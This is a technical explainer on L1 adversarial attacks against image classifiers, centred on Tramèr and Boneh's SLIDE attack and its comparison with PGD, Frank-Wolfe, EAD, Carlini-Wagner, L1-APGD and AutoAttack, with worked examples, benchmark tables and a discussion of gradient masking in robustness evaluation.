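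In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could now evade their distillation defence, both through transfer and through optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They wrote that earlier attacks had failed because of gradient masking. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. In preliminary tests on MNIST, the variant resisted many small perturbations, but an optimisation attack with $\kappa$ between 2 and 2.5 could still evade it.

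## How SLIDE spends a fixed budget on many pixels at once

A tester can run thousands of gradient computations per image because the test happens once, on a finished classifier. Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples for every batch of training images, so the attack must use much less computation. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried to train classifiers that resist several kinds of perturbation at once. They could use projected gradient descent (PGD) for L-infinity and L2 perturbations, but they found it very inefficient for L1 perturbations, and the strong alternatives took too much computation.

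Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE to generate adversarial examples for training with 20 gradient computations each. Their CIFAR-10 training took 80,000 steps with 128 images each, which required about 10 million adversarial examples and 205 million gradient computations. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) had already adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to the L1 norm in *EAD*, but their elastic-net attack (EAD) computes up to 9,000 gradients per example by default. At that maximum, the same training would have taken about 92 billion gradient computations.

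### Why steepest ascent moves one value at a time

At each step, PGD moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given step length. Close to the current image, a small change $v$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i v_i g_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. The best direction is therefore the solution of

$$\max_{\|v\| \le 1} \sum_i v_i g_i$$

The steepest step depends on the norm. Under the L-infinity norm, moving one pixel value does not reduce how far the others may move, so every value moves by the full amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under the L2 norm, the best direction is the gradient, scaled to length 1. Under the L1 norm, the sizes of all the changes share one total, so the gain is at most a weighted average of the gradient's absolute entries. This average is highest when the largest entry gets all the weight, so the steepest step changes a single pixel value.

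L1 steepest ascent is slow because it changes only one value per step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and 20 steps can change at most 20 of them. Tramèr and Boneh set the L1 limit for CIFAR-10 at 2000/255, about 7.84. Reaching that limit in 20 steps would take an average jump of 100 brightness levels out of 255 per step. The gradient describes the loss near the current image, so it may poorly predict the effect of such a large jump. Smaller jumps would need more steps, which would require too much computation for adversarial training.

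### The algorithm

SLIDE keeps the structure of PGD but updates many values at once. Its inputs are an image $x$ with correct label $y$, an L1 limit $\epsilon$, a number of steps, a step size $\gamma$ and a percentile $q$. It starts with a perturbation $r$ of zero and repeats these operations:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x + r$.
2. Ignore any pixel value that is already at 0 or 1 and that the gradient would push further out.
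3. Find the $q$-th percentile of the absolute gradient entries, and keep only the entries at or above it.
4. Build a vector $e$ that holds the sign of each kept entry and zero everywhere else.
5. Scale $e$ to an L1 norm of 1 and take a step: $r \leftarrow r + \gamma \, e / \|e\|_1$.
6. If the L1 norm of $r$ now exceeds $\epsilon$, replace $r$ with the nearest perturbation that respects the limit.

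If $m$ gradient entries pass the threshold, each corresponding pixel value moves by $\gamma/m$. The sizes of the entries determine which values move but not how far. Multiplying or dividing the whole gradient by a thousand would leave the step unchanged.

SLIDE therefore works when gradients are small, but not when the computer has rounded them to zero. So with a cross-entropy loss, it should fail on distilled networks, as several earlier attacks did.

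The last operation, projection onto the L1 ball, uses a method from Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*. It takes the absolute values of the perturbation, subtracts a common amount $\theta$ from all of them, sets any negative result to zero and restores the original signs:

$$r_i \leftarrow \text{sign}(r_i)\,\max(|r_i| - \theta,\, 0)$$

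To find $\theta$, the method sorts the absolute values from largest to smallest, $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$, and looks for the number $\rho$ of values that stay above zero. That is the largest $j$ for which $\mu_j$ exceeds $(\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_j - \epsilon)/j$. The amount to subtract is then

$$\theta = \frac{\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_\rho - \epsilon}{\rho}$$

For example, the absolute values of the perturbation (0.5, −0.3, 0.05) add up to 0.85, which exceeds a limit of 0.6. Two values stay nonzero after projection, so $\theta = (0.8 - 0.6)/2 = 0.1$, and the projected perturbation is (0.4, −0.2, 0). Shrinking all three values by the same percentage would also meet the limit, but the result would be further from the original, at an L2 distance of 0.17 instead of 0.15.

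Subtraction also removes the smallest changes completely. Once SLIDE has used up its budget, each step enlarges the changes to the values it selects, and the projection then shrinks every remaining change by the same amount. A pixel's change keeps growing only if the gradient selects that pixel often enough to outpace the subtraction. SLIDE can therefore change many pixels in the early steps and later restore those that matter little.

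Sorting $n$ values takes time proportional to $n \log n$, and Duchi and colleagues also give a version without sorting whose expected time is proportional to $n$. For an image with a few thousand values, the projection takes little time compared with running the network forwards and backwards. It does not enforce the pixel limits, so a step can push a value slightly past 0 or 1. SLIDE clips such values after projecting. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) later replaced this shortcut with an exact projection.

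### A step worked by hand

Suppose an image has five pixels, the gradient of the loss is (0.9, −0.5, 0.4, 0.1, −0.05), and the step size is 0.2. If SLIDE keeps the signs of the two entries largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero, it gets (1, −1, 0, 0, 0). This vector has an L1 norm of 2, so SLIDE splits the step equally, brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 and darkening pixel 2 by 0.1. To first order, the loss rises by $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.14$.

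| Entries kept | Change to the five pixels | First-order rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (steepest ascent) | (0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.18 |
| 2 (SLIDE) | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.14 |
| 5 | (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, 0.04, −0.04) | 0.078 |

On this measure SLIDE's step is worse than the steepest one, because spreading the same total change over several pixels always gives a smaller gain unless the largest gradient entries tie. SLIDE's benefit comes in later steps. If pixel 1 started at 0.8, the steepest step would turn it fully white, and the attack could gain nothing more from it. SLIDE would raise it only to 0.9 and would also change pixel 2. The first-order figures also assume that the gradient stays constant during the step, which becomes less likely the further a single pixel moves.

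Suppose pixel 1 is already at 1. Its gradient entry is still 0.9, but the pixel cannot get brighter, so SLIDE ignores it and keeps the next two entries, −0.5 and 0.4. The step is (0, −0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) and the loss rises by 0.09. Without this rule, SLIDE would waste half of its step on pixel 1 and the loss would rise by only 0.05. Steepest ascent without the rule would make no further progress, because it would choose pixel 1, clipping would undo the change, and the unchanged image would produce the same gradient again. If the entry for pixel 1 were −0.9, SLIDE would keep it, because a white pixel can still be darkened.

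### How many values move

The percentile $q$ sets how many values change in one step. The table gives the approximate number of values that change in a CIFAR-10 image, and how much each one changes when the step size is 1.

| Percentile $q$ | Share of values kept | Values moved, out of 3,072 | Change to each, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 99% | 1% | 31 | 8 |
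| 80% | 20% | 614 | 0.4 |

At 99%, twenty steps can reach up to about 620 different values, against 20 for steepest ascent.

Tramèr and Boneh found that if they kept $q$ constant during adversarial training, the classifier learned to resist perturbations with that sparsity but did not become robust in general. They therefore drew $q$ at random between 80% and 99.5% each time they ran the attack. They also found that ten steps were too few for a strong attack on CIFAR-10, so they used 20. On MNIST they trained with 100 steps.

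Tramèr and Boneh introduced the threshold for efficiency. Croce and Hein later gave a partial theoretical justification. The usual derivation of the one-value step ignores the limits on pixel values. With those limits included, changing a single value often can't use the whole budget. The best step then changes the value with the largest gradient entry as far as its limits allow, then the next, until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, such a step changes more than $2\epsilon$ values on average, or more than 24 when $\epsilon = 12$. That is close to the 31 values that SLIDE changes at $q = 99\%$. However, the calculation applies to a step as long as the entire budget. For a short step, one value usually has enough room, so the best step again changes only that value.

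Croce and Hein also object that a fixed $q$ is suboptimal because the right number of values to change depends on the image and its gradient. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that L1-AutoAttack, the set of attacks Croce and Hein assembled, found spread-out L1 perturbations that SLIDE had missed.

The percentile describes only one step, and later steps may keep adding to the same few pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how far SLIDE's success depends on such build-ups. With an L1 limit of 4, SLIDE fooled an undefended wide residual network for CIFAR-10 on 89.3% of the images the network had classified correctly. When they capped the change to any value at 32 levels out of 255, SLIDE still succeeded on 88.1%. The cap roughly halved the median size of the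 largest change, which suggests that the median had been about 62 levels, a quarter of the full range. SLIDE does concentrate its changes, but on this network its success hardly depends on this. The capped version also used a more exact projection than the original, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the cap.

### Against projected gradient descent and Frank-Wolfe

Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with two other fixed-budget L1 attacks. One was PGD with the one-value step. The other, from *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection. Kang, Sun and colleagues chose it because they considered it too complicated to project onto the set of permitted images, which is an L1 ball cut off by the pixel limits.

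At each step, the Frank-Wolfe attack computes the gradient and constructs the permitted image that would have the highest loss if the loss were linear. It moves pixel values all the way to 0 or 1, starting with those whose gradient entries are largest in magnitude, until the remaining budget is too small for a full move. It then uses what remains on the next value. If the budget in the five-pixel example were 0.8, with pixel 1 at 0.5 and pixel 2 at 0.6, the attack would aim for an image with pixel 1 brighter by 0.5 and pixel 2 darker by 0.3.

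The attack then moves towards that target image, going the whole way at step 1, half the way at step 2, a third of the way at step 3, and so on. An average of permitted images is itself permitted, so the attack never leaves the permitted region.

Tramèr and Boneh ran all three attacks on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for up to 1,000 steps and recorded the cross-entropy loss. They tried SLIDE at percentiles of 98%, 99% and 99.5% on MNIST, and from 85% to 99% on CIFAR-10. With a suitable $q$, SLIDE reached a far higher loss than either of the other attacks. On a new classifier, a poorly chosen percentile would lose part of this advantage.

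The researchers expected PGD to do badly, but were surprised that Frank-Wolfe did too. They suspect the cause is its shrinking steps. By step 50, the attack moves only a fiftieth of the way to its new target, so it can't easily recover from a bad start. Shrinking steps suit convex optimisation problems, but a neural network's loss has many local optima, and the early steps may leave the attack stuck near a poor one.

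Later results for a simpler model fit this explanation. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that Frank-Wolfe attacks on logistic regression ran faster than PGD and lowered the classifier's accuracy further. With two classes, the gradient of logistic regression points in the same direction everywhere, so even a large first step moves the right way. The paper also shows Frank-Wolfe flipping a deep network's label for individual CIFAR-10 images in 15 steps, with an L1 budget of only 64/255 and a few pixels changed at most. Frank-Wolfe can therefore find very sparse adversarial examples for deep networks, even if it raises the loss less than SLIDE does.

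Loss is an indirect measure of an attack's success. At a cross-entropy of 10, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of about 0.00005, so it has already mislabelled the image, and raising the loss to 20 would not change that. The comparison shows which method optimises better under an L1 limit, which matters for training, but it does not show how many images each attack gets misclassified. Tramèr and Boneh measured that for SLIDE and EAD.

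### Against the elastic-net attack

EAD minimises the Carlini-Wagner objective with an L1 term added:

$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the margin between logits, and setting $\beta$ to 0 gives the Carlini-Wagner attack. The L1 term has a kink at zero, which ordinary gradient steps handle badly, so after each gradient step EAD resets every change no larger than $\beta$ to zero and shrinks every larger change by $\beta$. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable and adding the L1 term. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 then barely reduced the average L1 size of the perturbation, from 22.5 to 22.3. With the resetting step, the same increase in $\beta$ reduced it from 22.6 to 13.6.

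EAD runs its search for nine values of $c$, with 1,000 steps each, and returns the successful image with the smallest distortion. On CIFAR-10 with random target classes, its perturbations had an average L1 norm of 6.1, compared with 13.6 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Their average L2 norm was larger, at 0.61 compared with 0.39.

For each network, Tramèr and Boneh attacked 1,000 test images with SLIDE, EAD and the Pointwise Attack, which uses only the classifier's predicted labels. SLIDE ran for 100 steps from each of 40 starting points on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. EAD and the Pointwise Attack have no fixed budget, so Tramèr and Boneh discarded any perturbation from these two attacks with an L1 norm above 10 on MNIST or 7.84 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under attack. The last column counts an image as correct only if all three attacks failed on it.

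| Network | No attack | SLIDE | EAD | Pointwise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 99.4% | 13.0% | 18.8% | 72.1% | 12.4% |
| MNIST, trained with SLIDE | 98.9% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 91.6% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 95.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with SLIDE | 90.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 84.7% | 66.2% |

SLIDE matched or beat EAD on three of these networks and trailed by 0.2 points on the fourth. Adding the other attacks to SLIDE lowered accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. EAD beat SLIDE by up to 8.5 points on some networks trained against other norms.

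In the rows for networks trained with SLIDE, neither EAD nor the Pointwise Attack, two other L1 attacks, reduced accuracy much further than SLIDE did. A much larger drop would have suggested that the networks had learned to resist SLIDE in particular.

SLIDE's computational advantage over EAD is smaller in this comparison than in training. With all its restarts, SLIDE computed 4,000 gradients per MNIST image and 2,000 per CIFAR-10 image, while EAD computes 9,000 by default. The results therefore support SLIDE when it is run with these restarts, but they do not show that the version used in CIFAR-10 training, which takes 20 steps from a single starting point, would match EAD.

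### SLIDE and Carlini-Wagner side by side

| | Carlini-Wagner, L2 version | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | smallest change that flips the label | highest loss within a fixed limit |
| Norm | L2 | L1 |
| Loss | margin between logits, flat once the lead reaches $\kappa$ | cross-entropy, which never becomes flat |
| Stopping rule | ends after a set number of values of $c$ and keeps the closest success | ends after a set number of steps |
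| Gradients per image | 9,000 in Chen and colleagues' tests | 20 in CIFAR-10 training, 2,000 to 4,000 in testing |
| Final image | just past the boundary when $\kappa = 0$ | usually at the L1 limit, often well past the boundary |

In the two-pixel linear classifier used to explain the Carlini-Wagner attack, the correct class leads by 1, and a change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ reduces the lead by $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$. With $\kappa = 0$, the Carlini-Wagner attack stops at the boundary, at an L2 distance of 0.2. If SLIDE has an L1 limit of 0.5 and keeps one gradient entry per step, it changes only pixel 2, where each unit of change reduces the lead most. It continues after the label flips, and when it reaches the limit, the wrong class leads by 1.

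With $\kappa = 1$, the Carlini-Wagner attack reaches the same lead by changing the pixels by 0.24 and 0.32. Its perturbation is smaller than SLIDE's in the L2 norm, which it is designed to minimise (0.4 against 0.5), while SLIDE's is smaller in the L1 norm, which SLIDE is designed to limit (0.5 against 0.56).

SLIDE's budget affects how far an image moves into the wrong class, as the confidence parameter does for Carlini-Wagner. If a tester compares SLIDE with Carlini-Wagner at a confidence of 0, the images may therefore differ greatly in how far they are inside the wrong class, as well as in the norm used to limit the perturbation.

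If SLIDE's limit in the two-pixel example were 0.2, it would reduce the correct class's lead from 1 to 0.2 and leave the label unchanged. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit, so it would increase the perturbation until the label changed. Its success rate on an undefended network is close to 100% almost regardless of how robust the network is, so testers learn more from the size of the perturbations. With SLIDE, they measure the network's remaining accuracy, which means little unless they also state the L1 limit.

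## What it means to call an attack strong

Researchers call both Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE strong attacks, but "strong" can mean four different things. A strong attack may fool undefended networks on nearly every image, find very small perturbations, succeed against networks trained to resist it, or need few gradient computations. Many attacks do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For testing a defence, success against resistant networks matters most, because an attack that fails against them makes the defence look better than it is.

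### Success on undefended networks

Nearly any attack can fool an undefended network. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 42 implementations of L2 attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network without limiting the size of the perturbation. The network misclassified at least 98.6% of the images under 36 of them. Those 36 included four versions of the fast gradient method, a single-step attack that the benchmark repeated at a series of step sizes. The best versions of Carlini-Wagner reached 100%, so success rates barely distinguish one of the crudest attacks from one of the most careful.

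A low success rate is more informative than a high one. With no limit on the perturbation, a working attack should eventually fool any classifier, so Cinà and colleagues treat a shortfall as a sign of a mistake in applying the attack. Near-zero accuracy on the undefended classifier is therefore a useful check that the attack runs, but it doesn't show that the attack would find the weaknesses of a harder target.

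### Small distortion and low cost

AttackBench separates attacks by the size of their perturbations. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any attack found and treat these as the results of one ideal attack. They then plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, for the ideal attack and for each real one. If $A$ is the area under an attack's curve, $A^*$ the area under the ideal curve, $\rho$ the accuracy on unaltered images and $\epsilon_0$ the budget at which the ideal attack leaves no image correct, the attack's optimality is

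$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Suppose the classifier gets two images right, and the ideal attack flips them at distances 0.2 and 0.4. Then $\epsilon_0$ is 0.4 and $A^*$ is 0.3. An attack that needs distances of 0.25 and 0.6 still has a success rate of 100%, but its area up to $\epsilon_0$ is 0.325, so its optimality is 0.075/0.1, or 75%.

Among the 36 implementations that succeeded on almost every image, optimality ranged from 44% to 99%. It can be even lower on unusual networks. One of the benchmark's defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps when the input changes slightly. One version of DeepFool fooled this network on every image, but its optimality was only 0.9% because its perturbations were far larger than necessary.

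Two successors to Carlini-Wagner are designed to find equally small perturbations with less computation. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) avoids the search for the constant $c$. At each step it moves along the gradient and then rescales the perturbation to a chosen length. If the resulting image fools the classifier, DDN shortens that length for the next step; otherwise it lengthens it. FMN (fast minimum-norm) adjusts the size similarly but treats it as an upper limit, and it has versions for the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

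*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* reports that DDN needed as few as 100 iterations to match the L2 distances of the best existing attacks, while Carlini-Wagner often needs thousands. AttackBench compared the attacks under the same limit of about 1,000 gradient computations per image. The table gives optimality, with success rates in brackets, for the versions in one software collection, the Adversarial Library.

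| CIFAR-10 network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0% (100%) | 98.0% (100%) | 97.5% (99.6%) |
| Adversarially trained with data augmentation | 94.4% (99.9%) | 96.6% (100%) | 96.4% (100%) |
| Adversarially trained to resist unseen attacks | 81.3% (100%) | 98.0% (100%) | 93.7% (99.9%) |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.0% (94.8%) | 83.2% (100%) | 81.2% (100%) |
| Certified defence | 58.2% (88.1%) | 88.7% (100%) | 85.2% (98.1%) |
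| Average optimality | 81.8% | 92.9% | 90.8% |

The three attacks perform almost equally well on the undefended network. Carlini-Wagner falls behind mainly on the defended ones, most clearly on the network with a certified defence, which is trained to make its robustness provable. This is partly because Cinà and colleagues had to shorten its search, which in most versions takes 10,000 steps for each value of $c$ by default. The comparison therefore shows that Carlini-Wagner uses its computation less efficiently, but not how much of the gap a full run would close. The version also matters, since another library's Carlini-Wagner scored 95.2% on the network trained to resist unseen attacks.

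DDN shares first place in the L2 ranking for CIFAR-10 with APGD (Auto-PGD), a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. APGD also leads in the L-infinity norm, both in its basic form and in a targeted form that tries several wrong classes. The L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner is among the five weakest attacks in that norm, with an average optimality of 62.5%, so the L2 version's reputation does not apply to it. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) leads in the L1 norm, with 93.2% against 90.9% for APGD's L1 version. AttackBench does not include SLIDE.

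Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise the same experiments and again name DDN, APGD and PDPGD among the most reliable attacks, along with σ-zero, which minimises the number of changed pixels. They warn that accuracy and speed can conflict. On ImageNet, L1-APGD beat PDPGD by less than one point of optimality but took about three times as long. The L0 attack VFGA is very fast and needs few gradients because it stops early, but its success rate fell from 94.4% on CIFAR-10 to 63.6% on ImageNet.

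### Success on networks trained to resist

An attack's results on an undefended network are weak evidence of how it will do on a network trained against similar attacks. Tramèr and Boneh counted an image as correct only if the network withstood every attack they tried in a given norm. By this measure, training on L1 attacks raised accuracy under L1 attacks from 12.4% to 78.5% on MNIST and from 0% to 66.2% on CIFAR-10. They also attacked their networks in other norms and measured accuracy the same way.

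| Network | No attack | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, trained on L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST, trained on L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, trained on L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, trained on all three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
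| CIFAR-10, undefended | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

The budgets were 10 (L1), 2 (L2) and 0.3 (L-infinity) on MNIST, and 2000/255 (L1) and 4/255 (L-infinity) on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 test images per dataset, a figure such as 66.2% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

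A network can resist attacks in one norm and still be completely vulnerable to attacks in another. The MNIST network trained on L1 attacks was 78.5% accurate under L1 attacks and 0% accurate under L-infinity attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on several norms, using whichever attack was most damaging to each training image. These networks were protected against a broader range of attacks, but in each norm they were less accurate than a network trained on that norm alone.

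### A network that hides its gradients

The MNIST network trained on L-infinity attacks has almost no resistance to L1 and L2 attacks, but Tramèr and Boneh would have missed this if they had used only gradient attacks. The next table compares this network with the L1-trained network in the L1 rows and the L2-trained network in the L2 rows.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Accuracy, trained on L-infinity | Accuracy, trained on the attack's norm |
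|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE (L1) | yes | 66.9% | 78.6% |
| EAD (L1) | yes | 58.4% | 81.0% |
| Pointwise Attack (L1) | no | 15.0% | 91.6% |
| Projected gradient descent (L2) | yes | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | yes | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Boundary Attack (L2) | no | 14.0% | 81.7% |

Tests that include the Boundary Attack show that L2 training protects against L2 attacks better than L-infinity training does. Tests with only projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner suggest that L-infinity training is slightly better. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while checking that the label stays wrong, so it needs only the network's labels. The Pointwise Attack also starts from a misclassified image, and resets pixels to their original values as long as the label stays wrong.

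Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the network's first layer. Training had reduced most of its filters to very small weights and turned three of them into thresholds. In the original network of this type, which Mądry and colleagues trained, one of these filters computes approximately

$$z = 1.34 \cdot \max(x - 0.3,\, 0)$$

for a pixel value $x$. The output is zero for a black pixel and stays zero until the pixel reaches 0.3. At 0.8, it is 0.67. Another filter has a threshold of 0.7, which matters for white pixels.

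An L-infinity attack with a limit of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, so it cannot switch the filter on. Within this limit the loss is smooth, though rather flat, and gradient attacks can search it properly. L1 and L2 budgets allow much larger changes to individual pixels. An L1 budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, and an L2 budget of 2 can turn four. These changes would switch filters on and could change the label, but the filters' gradient is zero for every pixel value below 0.3. Most of an MNIST image is black, so at the start of the search almost none of these filters helps a gradient attack find which pixels to brighten.

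Carlini-Wagner's failure here shows that comparing a network's accuracy under one attack before and after adding a defence can overstate the defence's benefit. Within the L2 budget of 2, the attack left the undefended MNIST network with 10.4% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one with 78.4%, an apparent gain of 68 points. Combining all the L2 attacks gives 8.5% and 11.3%, a gain of less than three points. Carlini-Wagner's strong result on the undefended network did not predict its failure on the L-infinity-trained one.

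Training directly on L1 or L2 attacks did not cause this problem, as the last column of the table shows. Training on all three norms caused it to a lesser extent, with the network keeping 71.8% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that a network trained on strong gradient attacks can lower its training loss by masking its gradients as well as by becoming more robust.

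Gradient-free attacks are not stronger in general. On the CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity attacks, SLIDE, which uses gradients, reduced accuracy to 19.4%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack reduced it to 52.7%. Gradient-free attacks are useful to a tester because threshold filters and similar obstacles do not stop them. If they beat a gradient attack by a wide margin, the gradient attack has probably failed to search properly.

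### The pixel limits that earlier L1 attacks neglected

SLIDE also has a weakness that does not depend on masked gradients. A permitted image must keep its perturbation within the L1 budget and its pixel values between 0 and 1. SLIDE first projects onto the L1 budget and then clips the pixels. Croce and Hein proved that this never leaves a larger L1 perturbation than the exact projection onto both conditions, and often leaves a smaller one.

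Suppose two pixels have the values 0.9 and 0.5, the L1 budget is 0.4, and a step has produced changes of 0.5 and 0.4. Projection onto the budget subtracts 0.25 from each change, leaving 0.25 and 0.15. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping reduces its change to 0.1. The final perturbation has an L1 norm of 0.25, which leaves 0.15 of the budget unused. The exact projection accounts for the first pixel's limit and returns changes of 0.1 and 0.3, which use the whole budget.

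An attack that uses the shortcut therefore cannot reach some permitted images. The problem is worse for L1 than for the other norms because L1 budgets are large enough to push individual pixels to their limits. Croce and Hein use a budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, compared with the usual 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. Their exact projection takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ pixel values, the same as the ordinary L1 projection with sorting.

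The pixel limits also change the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With gradient $g$, the best step under both conditions solves

$$\max_\delta \sum_i g_i\delta_i \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_1 \le \epsilon \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The solution divides the budget among several values instead of using it all on one, which partly justifies SLIDE's updates. Each value can move by at most $1-x_i$ or $x_i$, depending on the sign of its gradient entry. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that limit averages 0.5, which suggests that a budget of $\epsilon$ changes about $2\epsilon$ values. Croce and Hein prove that the expected number is at least $(\lfloor 3\epsilon \rfloor + 1)/2$, or 18.5 when $\epsilon = 12$.

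Their own attack, L1-APGD, does not take this exact step, because changing only about 24 of 3,072 values at a time would be slow. It keeps SLIDE's update, which moves all the selected values by the same amount, but varies how many it selects, starting with 20%. At regular checkpoints, it resets this number to two thirds of the number of values changed in the best perturbation so far. The attack therefore explores widely at first and later refines a few pixels. The step size starts at the full budget and shrinks when the number of selected values stops falling.

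L1-APGD also begins outside the permitted region. It uses three times the budget for the first 30% of its steps, twice the budget for the next 30%, and the real budget for the last 40%, projecting the result onto the smaller region each time the budget shrinks. The early phases give the attack a promising starting point that it might not have reached from inside the permitted region.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, with an L1 budget of 12 and 100 steps per attack. L1-APGD reduced accuracy more than SLIDE did on eleven of them, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. The table shows five of these networks. It also includes the L1 version of AutoAttack, which is a set of four attacks, and a longer run of SLIDE with ten restarts.

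| Network | No attack | SLIDE, 100 steps | L1-APGD, 100 steps | SLIDE, 10 restarts | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with L1-APGD | 87.1% | 66.6% | 61.3% | 65.9% | 60.3% |
| Trained on three norms | 82.1% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Trained on L2 | 89.1% | 32.3% | 27.1% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| Trained on L-infinity | 90.3% | 19.7% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 8.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.4% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 22.5% | 16.9% |

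On the first four networks, a single run of L1-APGD did better than ten runs of SLIDE. Repeating a search does not help much if each run has the same weakness. L1-APGD did not lead on the k-winners-take-all network, where other gradient attacks did even worse. Three of them left the network with at least 72.6% accuracy, while an attack that does not use gradients reduced it to 20.2%.

### AutoAttack

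No single attack in these comparisons wins everywhere, which is the reason for combining several. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. Croce and Hein introduced it in 2020 for the L2 and L-infinity norms, and later built the L1 version from these parts:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss that divides a margin between logits by another gap between logits.
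- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at specific wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that raise the loss.

Each attack in the ensemble can succeed where others fail. Defensive distillation has roughly the effect of multiplying every logit by 80, which can make the gradients of cross-entropy round to zero. This scaling does not change the loss in the targeted version of APGD, because that loss is a ratio and the factor cancels. Square Attack uses no gradients, and it was the attack that reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 20.2%. In the L1 version, the two forms of APGD take 100 steps from each of five starting points, and Square Attack can query the classifier up to 5,000 times per image.

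The fixed settings also prevent a tester from choosing weak ones, by accident or on purpose. Croce and Hein compared AutoAttack's results with the accuracies that the developers of several defences had published. One defence had a published L1 accuracy of 59.6%, which AutoAttack reduced to 7.6%. Another had a published accuracy of 81.2% but only 15.1% under AutoAttack, although Croce and Hein had to retrain that network from its developers' code.

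AutoAttack's result is still only an upper limit on robustness. Croce and Hein compared it with a combination of five older attacks, including SLIDE and EAD, that used more than twice as much computation. AutoAttack left lower accuracy than the combination on seven of the twelve networks, the same on one and slightly higher accuracy on four. One of the four was trained with L1-APGD, and on that network a single other attack did better than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein suspect that the network had partly adapted to the attack used in its training.

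### How the order changes with the network

A study from October 2026 shows how much the ranking of L1 attacks depends on the target. Shirian and colleagues ran SLIDE, L1-APGD and FMN for 100 steps each, once per image, without tuning them for individual networks. Their SLIDE used a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. The table gives attack success rates on images the network had classified correctly, with L1 budgets of 4 on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

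| Undefended network | SLIDE | L1-APGD | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.8% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 89.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 91.4% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
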